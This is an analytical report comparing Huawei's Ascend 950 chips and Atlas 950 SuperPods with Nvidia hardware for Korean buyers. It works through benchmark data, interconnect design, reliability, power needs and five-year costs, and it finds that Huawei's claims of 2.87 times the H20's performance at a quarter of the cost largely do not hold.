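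This calculation favors the Atlas 350 because it ignores the KV cache, the record of each conversation that the chip keeps in memory and rereads for every new token. Users share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. In a model with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3 70B, with one byte per stored value, a conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up about 0.65 GB. The Atlas 350 has 42 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 64 such conversations, so it runs out of memory before it catches up with the H20. With its memory full, it would produce at most about 800 tokens a second. The H20 has room for only 39 conversations but would produce about 1,600 tokens a second.

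Shorter conversations favour Huawei's chip. If they average 500 tokens, several hundred fit on the card, arithmetic becomes the limit, and the Atlas 350 is again 2.7 times as fast as the H20. Either chip can therefore be nearly three times as fast as the other, depending on the prompt, the length of the answer and the number of users. Spreading a model over many chips also changes the comparison, because each chip then holds fewer weights and has more room for caches.

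### Tests of the Ascend 950

Published measurements from 2026 cover the 950DT better than the 950PR, and none of them includes the H20.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran independent tests on a 950PR for the American chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They used microbenchmarks, small programs that each measure the speed of one part of a chip. In one of these, every memory read supplied the address of the next, so the program measured how long a single read takes. With up to 18 copies running, a read took about 134 nanoseconds. With 56 copies it took 182, and with 64 it took 391. The jump suggests that the chip has 56 cores of the kind that ran the program, and that the last eight copies had to wait for the first 56 to finish. A count of 56 matches Huawei's specification for the version of the chip on the Atlas 350.

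The chip that Shan and Patel tested had 128 GiB of memory, while the Atlas 350 has 112 GB. They attribute the variation to manufacturing, since only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target. The company sells the weaker ones as lower grades and pairs weak memory with weak processors. The monitoring software also showed the chip drawing 203 watts while idle. These results confirm parts of the design, but a delay in nanoseconds cannot be converted into tokens per second.

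DeepSeek has published results comparing the 950DT with the B200 on a complete model. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* ("Hardware differs 5.7-fold, tests only 2.7-fold"), a contributed article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reads the values off DeepSeek's charts, so they are approximate. Both chips ran the same model under the same settings. The decode test used 64 chips and a context of about 130,000 tokens. The system drafted three tokens ahead at a time, a common shortcut, with 75% of the drafts assumed to be usable.

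In prefill the 950DT processed between 29,900 and 31,900 tokens a second per chip, 37 to 38% of the B200's rate. The proportion barely moved as the workload grew fourfold. In decode it depended heavily on how many users each chip served:

| Users per chip | 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | 950DT as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% |
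| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The chips' specifications would have been a poor guide to these results. The 950DT has 18% of the B200's peak FP8 arithmetic but reached twice that share of its performance in prefill. According to 钛媒体, the B200 could not use all its arithmetic capacity because DeepSeek had set up the system to answer quickly and to limit traffic between chips. The 950DT has half the B200's bandwidth but was nearly as fast in decode with eight users. Fixed delays, such as waiting for messages from other chips, probably took up much of each step on both systems.

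The 93% is also the least useful number in the table, since few operators can afford to give each chip only eight users. DeepSeek reported that its live service delivers 138 tokens a second to each user. Comparing this speed with the charts, 钛媒体 estimates that each chip serves about 64 users, a load at which the 950DT produces 47% as much as the B200. According to *用昇腾950DT跑批量AI绘图，实际效率高不高啊？* (选购思维课, 2026), a self-published buying guide on the Chinese portal Sina, DeepSeek put the 950DT's decode output in live traffic at 42% of a B200-type Nvidia chip's.

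DeepSeek did not make either chip, so its results are more credible than Huawei's claims, but it is not neutral. Shan and Patel describe a trade in which Huawei supplies the computing power that DeepSeek cannot buy elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the models and engineering that make the hardware useful. A customer without DeepSeek's engineers should expect less performance from the same chip.

The results are also relevant to the 950PR, because it uses the same processor as the 950DT. A 950PR of the same grade might come close to the 950DT's 37% in prefill, but it would probably do much worse in decode because it has about a third of the memory bandwidth.

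Other favourable reports are harder to use. The same buying guide, 选购思维课, describes a test in October 2026 in which eight 950DTs outperformed Nvidia H200s at decode with many simultaneous users. A joint team involving the operator China Mobile ran the test at Huawei's research centre, and the guide gives no throughput figures. The guide also puts a single 950DT at 80 to 90% of an H200 in FP8 and 16-bit work. That is plausible for decode, since the 950DT has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth, but the version in the Atlas 650E server has only 41% of the H200's FP8 throughput.

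In December the Chinese developer MiniMax announced that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens a second on each 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a newer Blackwell product than the B200. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that M4 moves part of its KV cache to solid-state drives to work around the chip's limited memory. The comparison involves different models as well as different chips, so some or all of the result may come from M4 needing less computation per token.

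A July headline went further, claiming that the 950DT beat the B300, the chip inside the GB300. 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) explains in its text that an internet user outside China had calculated this result, in tokens per watt, from the 950DT's specifications, and nobody had run Kimi K3 on the hardware.

### Why the H20 is the wrong yardstick in Korea

Huawei first presented the comparison to Chinese partners. It made sense for them because many companies in China used the H20. Korean buyers, however, can choose stronger Nvidia chips.

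Huawei also chose to compare the chips on arithmetic speed, where the H20 is weakest. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H200's but kept 83% of its memory bandwidth. Almost any modern accelerator compares well with the H20 on arithmetic speed, but few do on memory bandwidth.

The Atlas 350 has 41% of the H200's FP8 arithmetic throughput and 29% of its memory bandwidth. Even in FP4, Huawei's card reaches 1,561 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200 in FP8. The Atlas 350's arithmetic throughput and memory bandwidth are each less than a fifth of the B200's.

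Huawei concedes that the 950PR trails the H200, but neither TrendForce nor Tom's Hardware reports how large the company thinks the gap is. Going by the specifications, a Korean company would need about two and a half Atlas 350 cards to match one H200 in FP8 arithmetic, and three and a half to match its memory bandwidth, not counting any performance lost in making the cards work together.

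## Whether a large cluster makes up for weaker chips

A large cluster partly makes up for weaker chips. The largest Atlas 950 SuperPod that Huawei lists has 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number in most press accounts. Its peak FP8 rate is lower than that of a single Vera Rubin NVL144, the Nvidia rack system Huawei chose for comparison. Fast links cut the time chips spend waiting for data, and tests on an older Huawei system support this. But the Atlas 950 needs about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's Blackwell racks for the same peak computing rate. The largest detailed test of the Ascend 950 so far seems to have used only 64 chips.

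### Why the links matter

*Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) defines a superpod as a large group of accelerators with its own fast, low-latency network. The term covers Huawei's systems, Nvidia's 72-chip racks and Google's pods of several thousand chips.

Such a network is necessary because of how engineers split a model among chips. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips multiply their slices separately, then must add their partial results before any of them can start on the next layer. Other methods give each chip different layers (pipeline parallelism) or different training examples (data parallelism). Some models use only a few of their sub-networks, called "experts", for each token, and engineers can put different experts on different chips.

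These methods produce very different amounts of traffic. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the Huawei paper on the network design used in the Atlas 950, analysed the training of an in-house model, MoE-2T. Tensor parallelism accounted for 53% of the data moved, and sequence parallelism, which divides long texts among chips, for 44%. Tensor-parallel traffic usually stays within a group of 8 to 64 neighbouring chips.

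In that analysis, there were 4,992 tensor-parallel transfers, typically of 360 MB each. An Ascend 950DT can send about 0.84 TB a second in each direction, so one transfer takes at least 0.43 milliseconds and all of them about 2 seconds. Over a 400-gigabit link, a common connection between ordinary AI servers, they would take about 36 seconds. Software can hide some of this time by calculating while data is being sent, but not when the next calculation needs that data.

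Delay between chips matters less than Huawei's emphasis on it suggests. Xu said that existing technology took about 3 microseconds to send a message between chips in different cabinets, and that Huawei had cut this to 2.1. If a model exchanges data 200 times for each token, the improvement saves 0.18 milliseconds of the 50 that a chatbot writing 20 tokens a second has for each token. The saving grows if every exchange takes several messages, but the amount of data the links can carry usually matters more.

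### From boards to a SuperPod

Liao and colleagues build the system up in layers. A board carries eight chips, each wired directly to the other seven. A cabinet holds eight boards, and each chip is also wired directly to one chip on every other board, so any of the 64 chips can reach any other in at most two hops, with the chip in between passing the message on. Sixteen cabinets, holding 1,024 chips in total, stand in a four-by-four grid, and each cabinet has direct links to the others in its row and column. Larger systems, of up to about 8,000 chips, need large switches to connect the groups of 16 cabinets.

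This design needs fewer switches, but each chip has less capacity for traffic leaving the cabinet than for traffic within it. By default, 16 of a chip's 72 communication lanes lead out of the cabinet. In Huawei's simulations, training with direct wiring inside the cabinet ran at 93 to 96% of the speed of training on a network with switches throughout, because most of the traffic was local.

Huawei uses its UnifiedBus (Lingqu) protocol for connections at every level of the SuperPod. A conventional AI server uses one kind of link between processor and accelerator, another between accelerators in the same server, and a third between servers, and converting data from one to another takes time. A single protocol also lets a chip read memory elsewhere in the SuperPod with an ordinary load instruction, much as it reads its own. Huawei advertises this as "unified memory addressing".

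Huawei says the SuperPod can address 256 TB in this way. The fast memory on 1,024 chips adds up to only 98 TB, so most of the 256 TB must be slower memory attached to the general-purpose processors. A 950DT reads its own memory at 4.0 TB a second but can receive data from other chips at only about a fifth of that rate. The shared memory is useful for storing old conversations or parts of a model that the chips seldom need, but it is too slow for the SuperPod to work like a single large chip.

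### Which sizes Huawei sells

In September 2025, Xu presented a SuperPod with up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, 128 for computing and 32 for communications, occupying 1,000 square metres. Huawei (2025) said that customers could expand it in steps of 64 chips. Huawei (2026) repeated the maximum of 8,192 when it introduced the system to foreign customers in Barcelona on 1 March. The technology press also reported this figure, for example in TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026).

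Huawei exhibited the system in Shanghai in July, at a conference that Li (2026) previewed for DigiTimes in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. By that month, the company's product page listed two configurations, one with 64 chips and one with the maximum of 1,024. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed the 1,024 maximum in September, when *중 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported that the next generation would raise it to 4,096 cards.

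The largest Atlas 950 that a customer can order therefore appears to have 1,024 chips, the same number as in Huawei's cloud clusters. The design that Huawei announced has 8,192. Huawei does not seem to have explained the change, but 1,024 is exactly the number that the UB-Mesh design can connect without the large switches, so Huawei may have postponed or dropped that last layer of switches.

No cluster size specific to Korea is public. Brandon Wu, Huawei's chief technology officer for the Asia-Pacific region, presented the Atlas 950 at a conference in Seoul on 7 October 2026. *100조 파라미터 시대…화웨이, 수천개 칩 ‘한 대처럼’ 묶는다* (박, 2026) reports that he described it as a system that joins thousands of accelerators. That description fits the 2025 announcement better than the current product page. Unless Huawei makes an exception for Korea, a buyer there can choose between one cabinet and sixteen.

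A customer who wants more than 1,024 chips can join several SuperPods over Ethernet. Xu described a "SuperCluster" that joins 64 full-size SuperPods this way, with more than 520,000 chips in total. A Korean customer could get 8,192 chips by joining eight of today's largest systems, but the links between the systems would be slower than the links inside them.

Smaller buyers have other options. Up to four Atlas 350 cards can share memory and computing power over UnifiedBus. The Atlas 850, an air-cooled server, holds eight chips. Huawei said in 2025 that customers could combine up to 128 of these servers, for a total of 1,024 chips.

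### The totals beside Nvidia's and Google's

Each cabinet delivers up to 58.8 PFLOPS (58.8 million billion operations a second) in FP8. Sixteen cabinets reach 0.94 EFLOPS, which Huawei rounds up to 1.

| Tightly linked system | Chips | Peak FP8, PFLOPS | Fast memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, one cabinet | 64 | 59 | 6 TB |
| Atlas 950, largest listed | 1,024 | 941 | 98 TB |
| Atlas 950, as announced in 2025 | 8,192 | 8,000 | 1,152 TB |
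| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 324 | 14 TB |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL144 | 144 | 1,200 | – |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 42,500 | 1,770 TB |

The NVL72 row uses the memory total from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) and doubles that paper's FP16 rate to get the FP8 rate. Nvidia also sells a newer version of this rack, the GB300 NVL72. The NVL144 rate comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*. The "144" refers to the number of pieces of silicon, with two in each package.

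Xu said in 2025 that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, which Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026. That ratio is for an Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips. With 1,024 chips, Huawei's system has 78% of the NVL144's FP8 rate and fills at least 16 cabinets. The Nvidia system takes up two racks, one for computing and one for cables and switches.

The 1,024-chip system has 2.9 times the arithmetic and seven times the memory of the older NVL72, but it needs 14 times as many chips. Three NVL72 racks on an ordinary network could match its arithmetic, though they would not be a single tightly linked system. This would be a handicap for some work, such as when a model or its stored conversations need far more than 14 TB of fast memory. Many customers would hardly notice, because the heaviest data traffic would stay inside each rack. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest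 open models, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.6 TB, which fits easily into one NVL72 or one Atlas 950 cabinet.

Huawei's claim to have the largest SuperPod is true only if Google's systems are excluded. Google had a pod of 4,096 chips years earlier. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 1.77 petabytes of memory for the Ironwood supercomputer, which works out to 9,216 chips. Google connects its chips mainly to their nearest neighbours, which Liao and colleagues consider poor for traffic in which every chip has to send data to every other. Even so, Ironwood has about 45 times the peak FP8 throughput of the largest Atlas 950 on Huawei's list.

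### Tests on the older CloudMatrix384

The best published evidence for Huawei's approach comes from CloudMatrix384, which links 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips. Its 48 servers are in 12 racks, and its switches are in four more. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that the switches connect all the chips at full speed, so a chip loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with a chip in another server rather than one in its own. The researchers work at Huawei and at SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers.

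Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. Every processor die in the decode group held one expert, so each token's data had to travel across the group at almost every layer, which would be very slow on a weak network. The researchers compared their results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 made for China.

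| Tokens per second per accelerator | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 (Ascend 910C) | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100, with the SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's test run | 7,839 | 2,325 |

Huawei's chip reached about 90% of the H100's output in both stages, although it has only 76% of the H100's 8-bit computing power. The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill figure of 6,688 tokens a second, but that projection assumes the work divides perfectly among the experts. The decode comparison favours the H100, which served 128 requests at a time while the 910C served 96. When the researchers required a new token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50, the 910C's output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip.

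Another experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the network. Engineers often divide a batch in two, so that one half can calculate while the other half waits for data. Splitting batches this way raised decode output by 6 to 9% on CloudMatrix384, compared with a reported 35% on H100 clusters. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to shorter waits on Huawei's network, which fits Huawei's claims about its links.

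Making up for weaker chips is harder with the Ascend 950. The 910C came close to the H100 in arithmetic and memory speed, so good links between chips had only a small gap to compensate for, while the version of the 950DT in the SuperPod has only about 20% of the B200's peak FP8 arithmetic. The Atlas 950 also relies mainly on direct links, with less capacity between cabinets, whereas CloudMatrix384 sends all its traffic through two levels of switches, as *StrataCL* (2026) describes. More than 1,000 of the older 910C systems are in use, which is evidence of Huawei's experience with large clusters but not a test of the new design.

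Training results from July 2026 show how much a cluster's performance also depends on software. For *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CloudMatrix384. With the published open-source set-up, the chips used only 11.67% of their peak arithmetic capacity for useful calculation, and communication took up 52% of their busy time. The useful share rose to 34.22% after the team changed how the model was split, the timing of transfers and the low-level programs.

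That improvement was equivalent to having nearly three times as many chips. It required a specialist team, which built an AI agent to help write faster programs for the hardware. A Korean company that runs the standard software on its SuperPod may get a third of the performance an expert team would get from the same machine, and better links alone will not change this.

### What is known about the Ascend 950 at scale

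DeepSeek's decode test of the 950DT used 64 chips, the number in one cabinet. It therefore provides little evidence about traffic between cabinets, where the new network differs most from the old one.

Xu projected that Huawei's full-size system of 8,192 chips would train a model at 4.91 million tokens a second, 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. It would have 21 times as many chips, so each would train at about 80% of the speed of an old one, and all of the projected gain would come from the number of chips. If performance shrinks in proportion to size, a 1,024-chip system would train only about twice as fast as the 384-chip one.

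Wu also told the Seoul audience that a conventional cluster of 100,000 cards, with a model of 10 trillion parameters, would spend only 44% of its time calculating and the rest communicating. With 50,000 cards, Wu said, a SuperPod-based system would perform three times as well as a conventional one. But removing every communication delay from the 100,000-card cluster would make it only 2.3 times as fast, and a cluster half that size should lose less time to communication. The threefold figure must therefore include some other advantage or assume a weaker conventional system. Both figures describe installations about 50 to 100 times as large as the biggest single system that Huawei lists.

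Simulations in the UB-Mesh paper are more favourable, with each chip keeping at least 95% of its performance as a cluster grows to 64 times its starting size. Huawei checked its simulator against prototype hardware, but nobody outside the company seems to have repeated the work.

### Failures

Every added chip or cable is another part that can fail. If a chip, together with its share of the memory and links, failed once in ten years on average, a cabinet of 64 chips would have a failure about every eight weeks, a system of 1,024 about every three and a half days, and a system of 8,192 about every 11 hours.

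In training, a single failure can stop the whole job because the other chips need the failed chip's results. If the system saves a copy of the model every hour and takes ten minutes to restart from it, each failure wastes about 40 minutes on average. At the failure rate assumed above, 1,024 chips would lose a little under 1% of their time and 8,192 chips about 6%. Reliability is therefore a much easier problem at the smaller maximum size. Failures disrupt inference less because an operator can send requests to other chips while one group is down.

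Liao and colleagues estimated that a cluster of about 8,000 chips would have a network failure every 98.5 hours with UB-Mesh and every 13.8 hours with a conventional network of switches. If each repair took 75 minutes, the network would be available 98.8% of the time with UB-Mesh, compared with 91.6% for the conventional network. Detecting failures faster and transferring the work automatically could raise UB-Mesh's availability to 99.78%.

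Most of this advantage comes from replacing optical links, which fail relatively often, with electrical cables. The paper's design uses electrical cables between the 16 cabinets of a group, but Huawei's product connects its cabinets entirely by optical links, so the estimates may be too favourable for the system on sale. Xu said that redesigned components had made Huawei's optical links 100 times as reliable and that the system could detect a fault and switch paths within about 100 nanoseconds. The product also has spare optical paths, and it keeps a link running at reduced speed when some of its lanes fail. Huawei has not published failure records from customers to support the hundredfold claim.

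The paper's design also includes a 65th chip in each cabinet, which takes over when another chip fails. Huawei's specification for the Atlas 950 lists 64. A buyer should ask whether the Atlas 950 includes the spare, because without it a failed chip leaves the cabinet one chip short until an engineer replaces it.

### Power for the same work

An Atlas 950 cabinet holds 64 AI processors and draws about 100 kW. Huawei's earlier *Atlas 900 PoD* held the same number and drew at most 43 kW. Sixteen Atlas 950 cabinets need about 1,600 kW, not counting any separate cabinets for communications.

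Data-centre operators usually plan for about 130 kW for an Nvidia NVL72 rack. At peak FP8 rates, that works out to about 2.5 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with about 0.6 trillion for the Atlas 950. A customer would need 2.9 NVL72 racks, drawing about 380 kW, to match the 941 PFLOPS of a 1,024-chip SuperPod, which uses 4.2 times as much power.

Peak rates exaggerate the B200's advantage over the 950DT, because the B200 reached a smaller share of its peak in DeepSeek's tests. The table below uses those results to estimate how much power the B200s equivalent to 1,024 Ascend chips would draw in NVL72 racks.

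| Basis of comparison | Power for B200s doing the same work | Power for 1,024 Ascend chips, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 arithmetic | 380 kW | 4.2 |
| Prefill, as tested | 680 kW | 2.3 |
| Decode, 64 users per chip | 870 kW | 1.8 |
| Decode, 8 users per chip | 1,720 kW | 0.9 |

The multiples are rough because the calculation assumes that every system draws its full rated power and that results from 64 chips hold for 1,024. At about 64 users per chip, a load similar to that of DeepSeek's live service, Huawei's system would need nearly twice the electricity. The two systems would need about the same amount only when each chip has so few users that both systems waste most of their capacity.

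### What a Korean data centre would need

Nearly all the electricity a cabinet draws turns into heat. Air alone cannot practically remove 100 kW from a cabinet 60 centimetres wide, so Huawei combines liquid cooling with air cooling. If water carried away all the heat and warmed by 10°C, each cabinet would need about 140 litres a minute, and sixteen would need about 2,300. The building must have pumps, heat exchangers, pipes to the cabinets, and equipment on the roof or outside to release the heat, and many older server rooms have none of these.

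The cabinet weighs 1,700 kg and stands on 0.84 square metres, a load of about two tonnes per square metre. Raised floors in older server rooms often cannot carry that much. The electrical supply is a smaller obstacle, because the cabinet accepts 380-volt three-phase power, the standard in Korean commercial buildings. It can also run on high-voltage direct current.

If cooling and power conversion add 30%, a 1,024-chip system needs about 2.1 MW. KEPCO, Korea's national power company, can normally deliver that from its 22.9-kilovolt distribution network if the local lines have spare capacity. The 8,192-chip design would need more than 16 MW. Customers above 10 MW normally need a connection to the 154-kilovolt transmission grid, and a Korean law in force since 2024 introduced a grid-impact assessment for users of that size. The 1,024-chip system, which is the one Huawei now lists, would avoid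 the assessment unless it shared a site with other large loads.

A single cabinet, which needs roughly 130 kW including cooling, is a more realistic start. A company without liquid cooling could choose the air-cooled Atlas 850 and spread the servers over more racks. The company would need more floor space and would still have to remove the same amount of heat per chip.

### The Atlas 960

Huawei has also reduced its plans for the next generation. In 2025 Xu announced an Atlas 960 SuperPod with 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS in FP8. The version Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). With half as many chips, it would match the computing power Huawei originally promised for the Atlas 950.

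The new system converts electrical signals to light a few centimetres from the chip, a method called near-packaged optics. Huawei says that 5,500 of these optical units replace 40,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kW. That is about 134 watts per chip, an indication of how much electricity a very large cluster can use to move data. Huawei also claims 99.8% availability, or about 17 hours of downtime a year.

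The system has shrunk, but it is also due earlier. Huawei now plans to release the 960DT chip in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, instead of at the end of that year. The 950DT was due in the last quarter of 2026, so it may be Huawei's best training chip for just a few months. A Korean company that does not need the capacity immediately has a reason to wait, or to ask whether Huawei will let it exchange its cabinets later.

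## Whether the system costs a quarter as much

Judging by Chinese prices, the system probably doesn't cost a quarter as much as Nvidia's. At the price the state-owned operator China Mobile appears to be paying, a 1,024-chip SuperPod would cost about two and a half times as much over five years as Nvidia racks that generate the same amount of text. The one-quarter figure seems to apply only to the cost of a single 950PR per unit of peak arithmetic, compared with an H20. No Korean price list is public, and a very large discount in Korea would change this conclusion.

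### What the two claims compare

ETNews published two cost claims on the same day in July 2026. According to TrendForce's account of the main report, Huawei Korea would offer 2.87 times the H20's inference performance at about a quarter of the cost. In the companion analysis, 권 expected Huawei to advertise less than half the price of Nvidia's accelerators in general, not just the H20. Neither account specifies whether the cost is for a chip, a card or a given amount of work.

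Chinese prices help to interpret them. In March, *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, put the price of a 950PR at about 50,000 yuan with ordinary DDR memory and 70,000 yuan with faster HBM. By September, Reuters reported, the 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan, and Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT, 20 to 50% above its quotes two months earlier. Reuters's sources blamed the rising cost of HBM.

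Nvidia does not publish prices for its data-centre chips, so the Nvidia rows below use older reported prices. These prices are probably too low, since Bloomberg reported in August that Nvidia had told customers of price increases above 15% (Ford and King, 2026, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*). Conversions use 6.71 yuan to the dollar, the rate in the September Reuters report.

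| Product | Price in yuan | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 50,000–70,000 | March 2026, unnamed sources |
| Ascend 950PR | over 80,000 | September 2026, unnamed sources |
| Atlas 350 card, with one 950PR | 111,000 | March 2026, press report |
| Ascend 950DT card | over 250,000 | September 2026, unnamed sources |
| Nvidia H20 | about 86,000–150,000 | 2024–2025, when on sale in China |
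| Nvidia B200 | about 200,000–270,000 | 2024, Jensen Huang's range of $30,000–40,000 |

Tom's Hardware reported the Atlas 350 price, citing BigGo Finance. That price is well above the other 950PR prices from the same month, perhaps because large customers negotiate discounts.

At these prices, even the cheapest 950PR costs a third as much as the most expensive H20, so none costs a quarter as much. At the 60,000 yuan Reuters reported for the start of 2026, a 950PR cost 40 to 70% as much as an H20. Dividing by 2.87, the ratio of their peak arithmetic rates, puts its cost per unit of arithmetic at 14 to 24% of the H20's, or 19 to 32% at 80,000 yuan. "A quarter of the cost" is therefore plausible in that sense. If that is what Huawei means, a buyer who reads the claim as 2.87 times the performance *and* a quarter of the price counts the speed advantage twice.

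Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, and the H20 has 2.9 times as much of it as the 950PR on the Atlas 350. By the same calculation, Huawei's chip at 80,000 yuan costs 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as the H20 per unit of bandwidth.

권's "less than half" matches the card price of a 950PR compared with a B200, but not that of a 950DT, which costs about as much as a B200 did in 2024. In DeepSeek's decode test at 64 users per chip, the 950DT produced less than half as many tokens as the B200.

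Korean prices could differ from all of these. In July, 정 reported that Huawei Korea was still working out its pricing strategy. Darth Sahara wrote in November that Huawei had prepared its pricing, but gave no figures. Huawei could charge less than in China to win its first customers, or more to cover the distributors' margin and local support.

### What a SuperPod costs in China

The best evidence for the price of a whole system is a China Mobile tender for 20,480 "supernode" cards. Digital China, the parent of one winning bidder, disclosed a bid of 11.666 billion yuan before tax for all the cards, according to 钛媒体's *神州数码：控股子公司中标中国移动新一代人工智能超节点设备集中采购项目*. That is about 570,000 yuan ($85,000) per card, the same average a brokerage calculated in 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026).

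These reports do not name the chip, but it is probably the 950DT. A November market summary, 中财网's *华为昇腾超节点规模商用 国产算力进入系统级优化时代* (2026), identifies the cards as Ascend, and China Mobile already runs a 1,024-card 950DT system in Beijing, according to 东方财富网's *华为昇腾950DT千卡超节点落地中国移动算力中心北京节点* (2026). 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) lists the five winners' shares as 6,144, 5,120, 4,096, 3,072 and 2,048 cards, which also fits because all are multiples of 1,024. On that reading, China Mobile is buying 20 full-size Atlas 950 systems at about 583 million yuan, or $87 million, each.

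The price covers 448 Ethernet switches and 82 sets of storage as well as the accelerators, but these extras explain little of the total. In a separate China Mobile tender for 640 storage sets, the price cap works out to 3.65 million yuan per set, based on figures in *23.35亿元！中国移动智算存储集采，规模为640套* (九九, 2026). At that rate, the 82 sets would account for under 3% of the supernode contract. Even if we assume each switch cost a million yuan, more than 530,000 yuan per card would remain for the SuperPods.

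A 950DT card at 250,000 yuan is less than half of that. The rest pays for general-purpose processors and their memory, cabinets, cooling, the server makers' margins and the internal network. A full system contains more than 1,300 interconnect chips and 4,000 optical modules, according to 快科技's *撑起万亿大模型！华为昇腾950超节点获全球顶级大奖* (2026). Huawei makes up for weaker chips with better links, which adds a cost that a comparison of card prices leaves out.

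A China Telecom tender points to a similar price. It capped bids at 25.8 billion yuan, including tax, for 5,248 servers. If each server holds eight chips and the tax rate is 13%, the cap comes to about 544,000 yuan per chip before tax.

China Mobile paid much less for earlier Ascend systems. 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026) reports orders of 6,208 cards for 2.06 billion yuan and 3,840 for about 1.29 billion, or roughly 335,000 yuan per card. The winning bidders' shares of the second order are multiples of 384, which suggests that China Mobile was buying the older CloudMatrix384. These orders are a poor guide to what a Korean buyer would pay for an Atlas 950.

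### Five years of equal output

A fair comparison is based on the cost of doing the same work. Chinese buyers increasingly judge systems this way, on effective computing power and cost per token, according to research summarised in 中财网's *昇腾超节点放量加速 国产算力从备选变必选* (2026).

The example below compares one 1,024-chip SuperPod with enough Nvidia NVL72 racks to match its decode output. In DeepSeek's test at 64 users per chip, a 950DT produced 47% as many tokens as a B200, so matching the SuperPod takes 481 B200s, or 6.7 racks.

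| Cost over five years, $ million | Atlas 950, 1,024 chips | Nvidia NVL72, 6.7 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, with network and storage | 87 | 34 |
| Electricity, including cooling | 12 | 6 |
| Power and cooling equipment | 8 | 4 |
| Extra software work | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **112** | **44** |

Only Huawei's purchase price comes from a recent contract. The other inputs are:

- **Nvidia purchase (assumed):** $4.6 million per rack, which is $4 million plus the 15% increase, and $3 million for storage and outside switches.
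- **Electricity (tariff assumed):** 180 won, or about $0.13, per kilowatt-hour, close to the average that KEPCO has charged large industrial users since late 2024. The systems draw 1,600 and 870 kW, and cooling and power conversion add 30% (assumed).
- **Power and cooling equipment (assumed):** $5,000 per kilowatt of computing load.
- **Software (assumed):** ten engineers for two years and five for the next three, at $150,000 a year each.

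On these figures, Huawei's system costs 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's. The result depends mainly on the purchase price. To match Nvidia's total cost, Huawei would have to sell the SuperPod for about $19 million, which is 78% below the apparent Chinese price and half of what 1,024 bare 950DT cards cost in China. The system could not cost a quarter as much as Nvidia's on these assumptions, because even if Huawei gave the machine away, the other costs would come to $25 million, or 57% of Nvidia's total.

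Other assumptions matter less. The totals would match only if an Nvidia rack cost nearly $15 million, more than three times the assumed price. A higher electricity tariff would raise Huawei's total more than Nvidia's, because Huawei's system uses more power. Even at eight users per chip, the lightest load in DeepSeek's test and the one that favours Huawei most, Nvidia's total for the same work would be only about $85 million.

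The claim does not hold even with Huawei's own efficiency figures. 快科技 reports that the Atlas 950 uses 45% of its arithmetic capacity, about 1.8 times the industry average. If the Nvidia racks used only the average 25%, about 5.2 of them would match the SuperPod, fewer than in the example.

The calculation assumes that the buyer can get Nvidia's racks. A company that has to wait a year for them loses a year of revenue, which could exceed the difference in price. For that company, the SuperPod's advantage is earlier delivery, if Huawei can provide it.

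### Where the 950PR could save money

The case for the cheaper chip is stronger in prefill, the work Huawei designed it for. Assuming it matches the 950DT, which runs prefill at 37% of a B200's speed, replacing a server with eight B200s would take 22 cards. If the model fits on one card, the cards need no special network between them.

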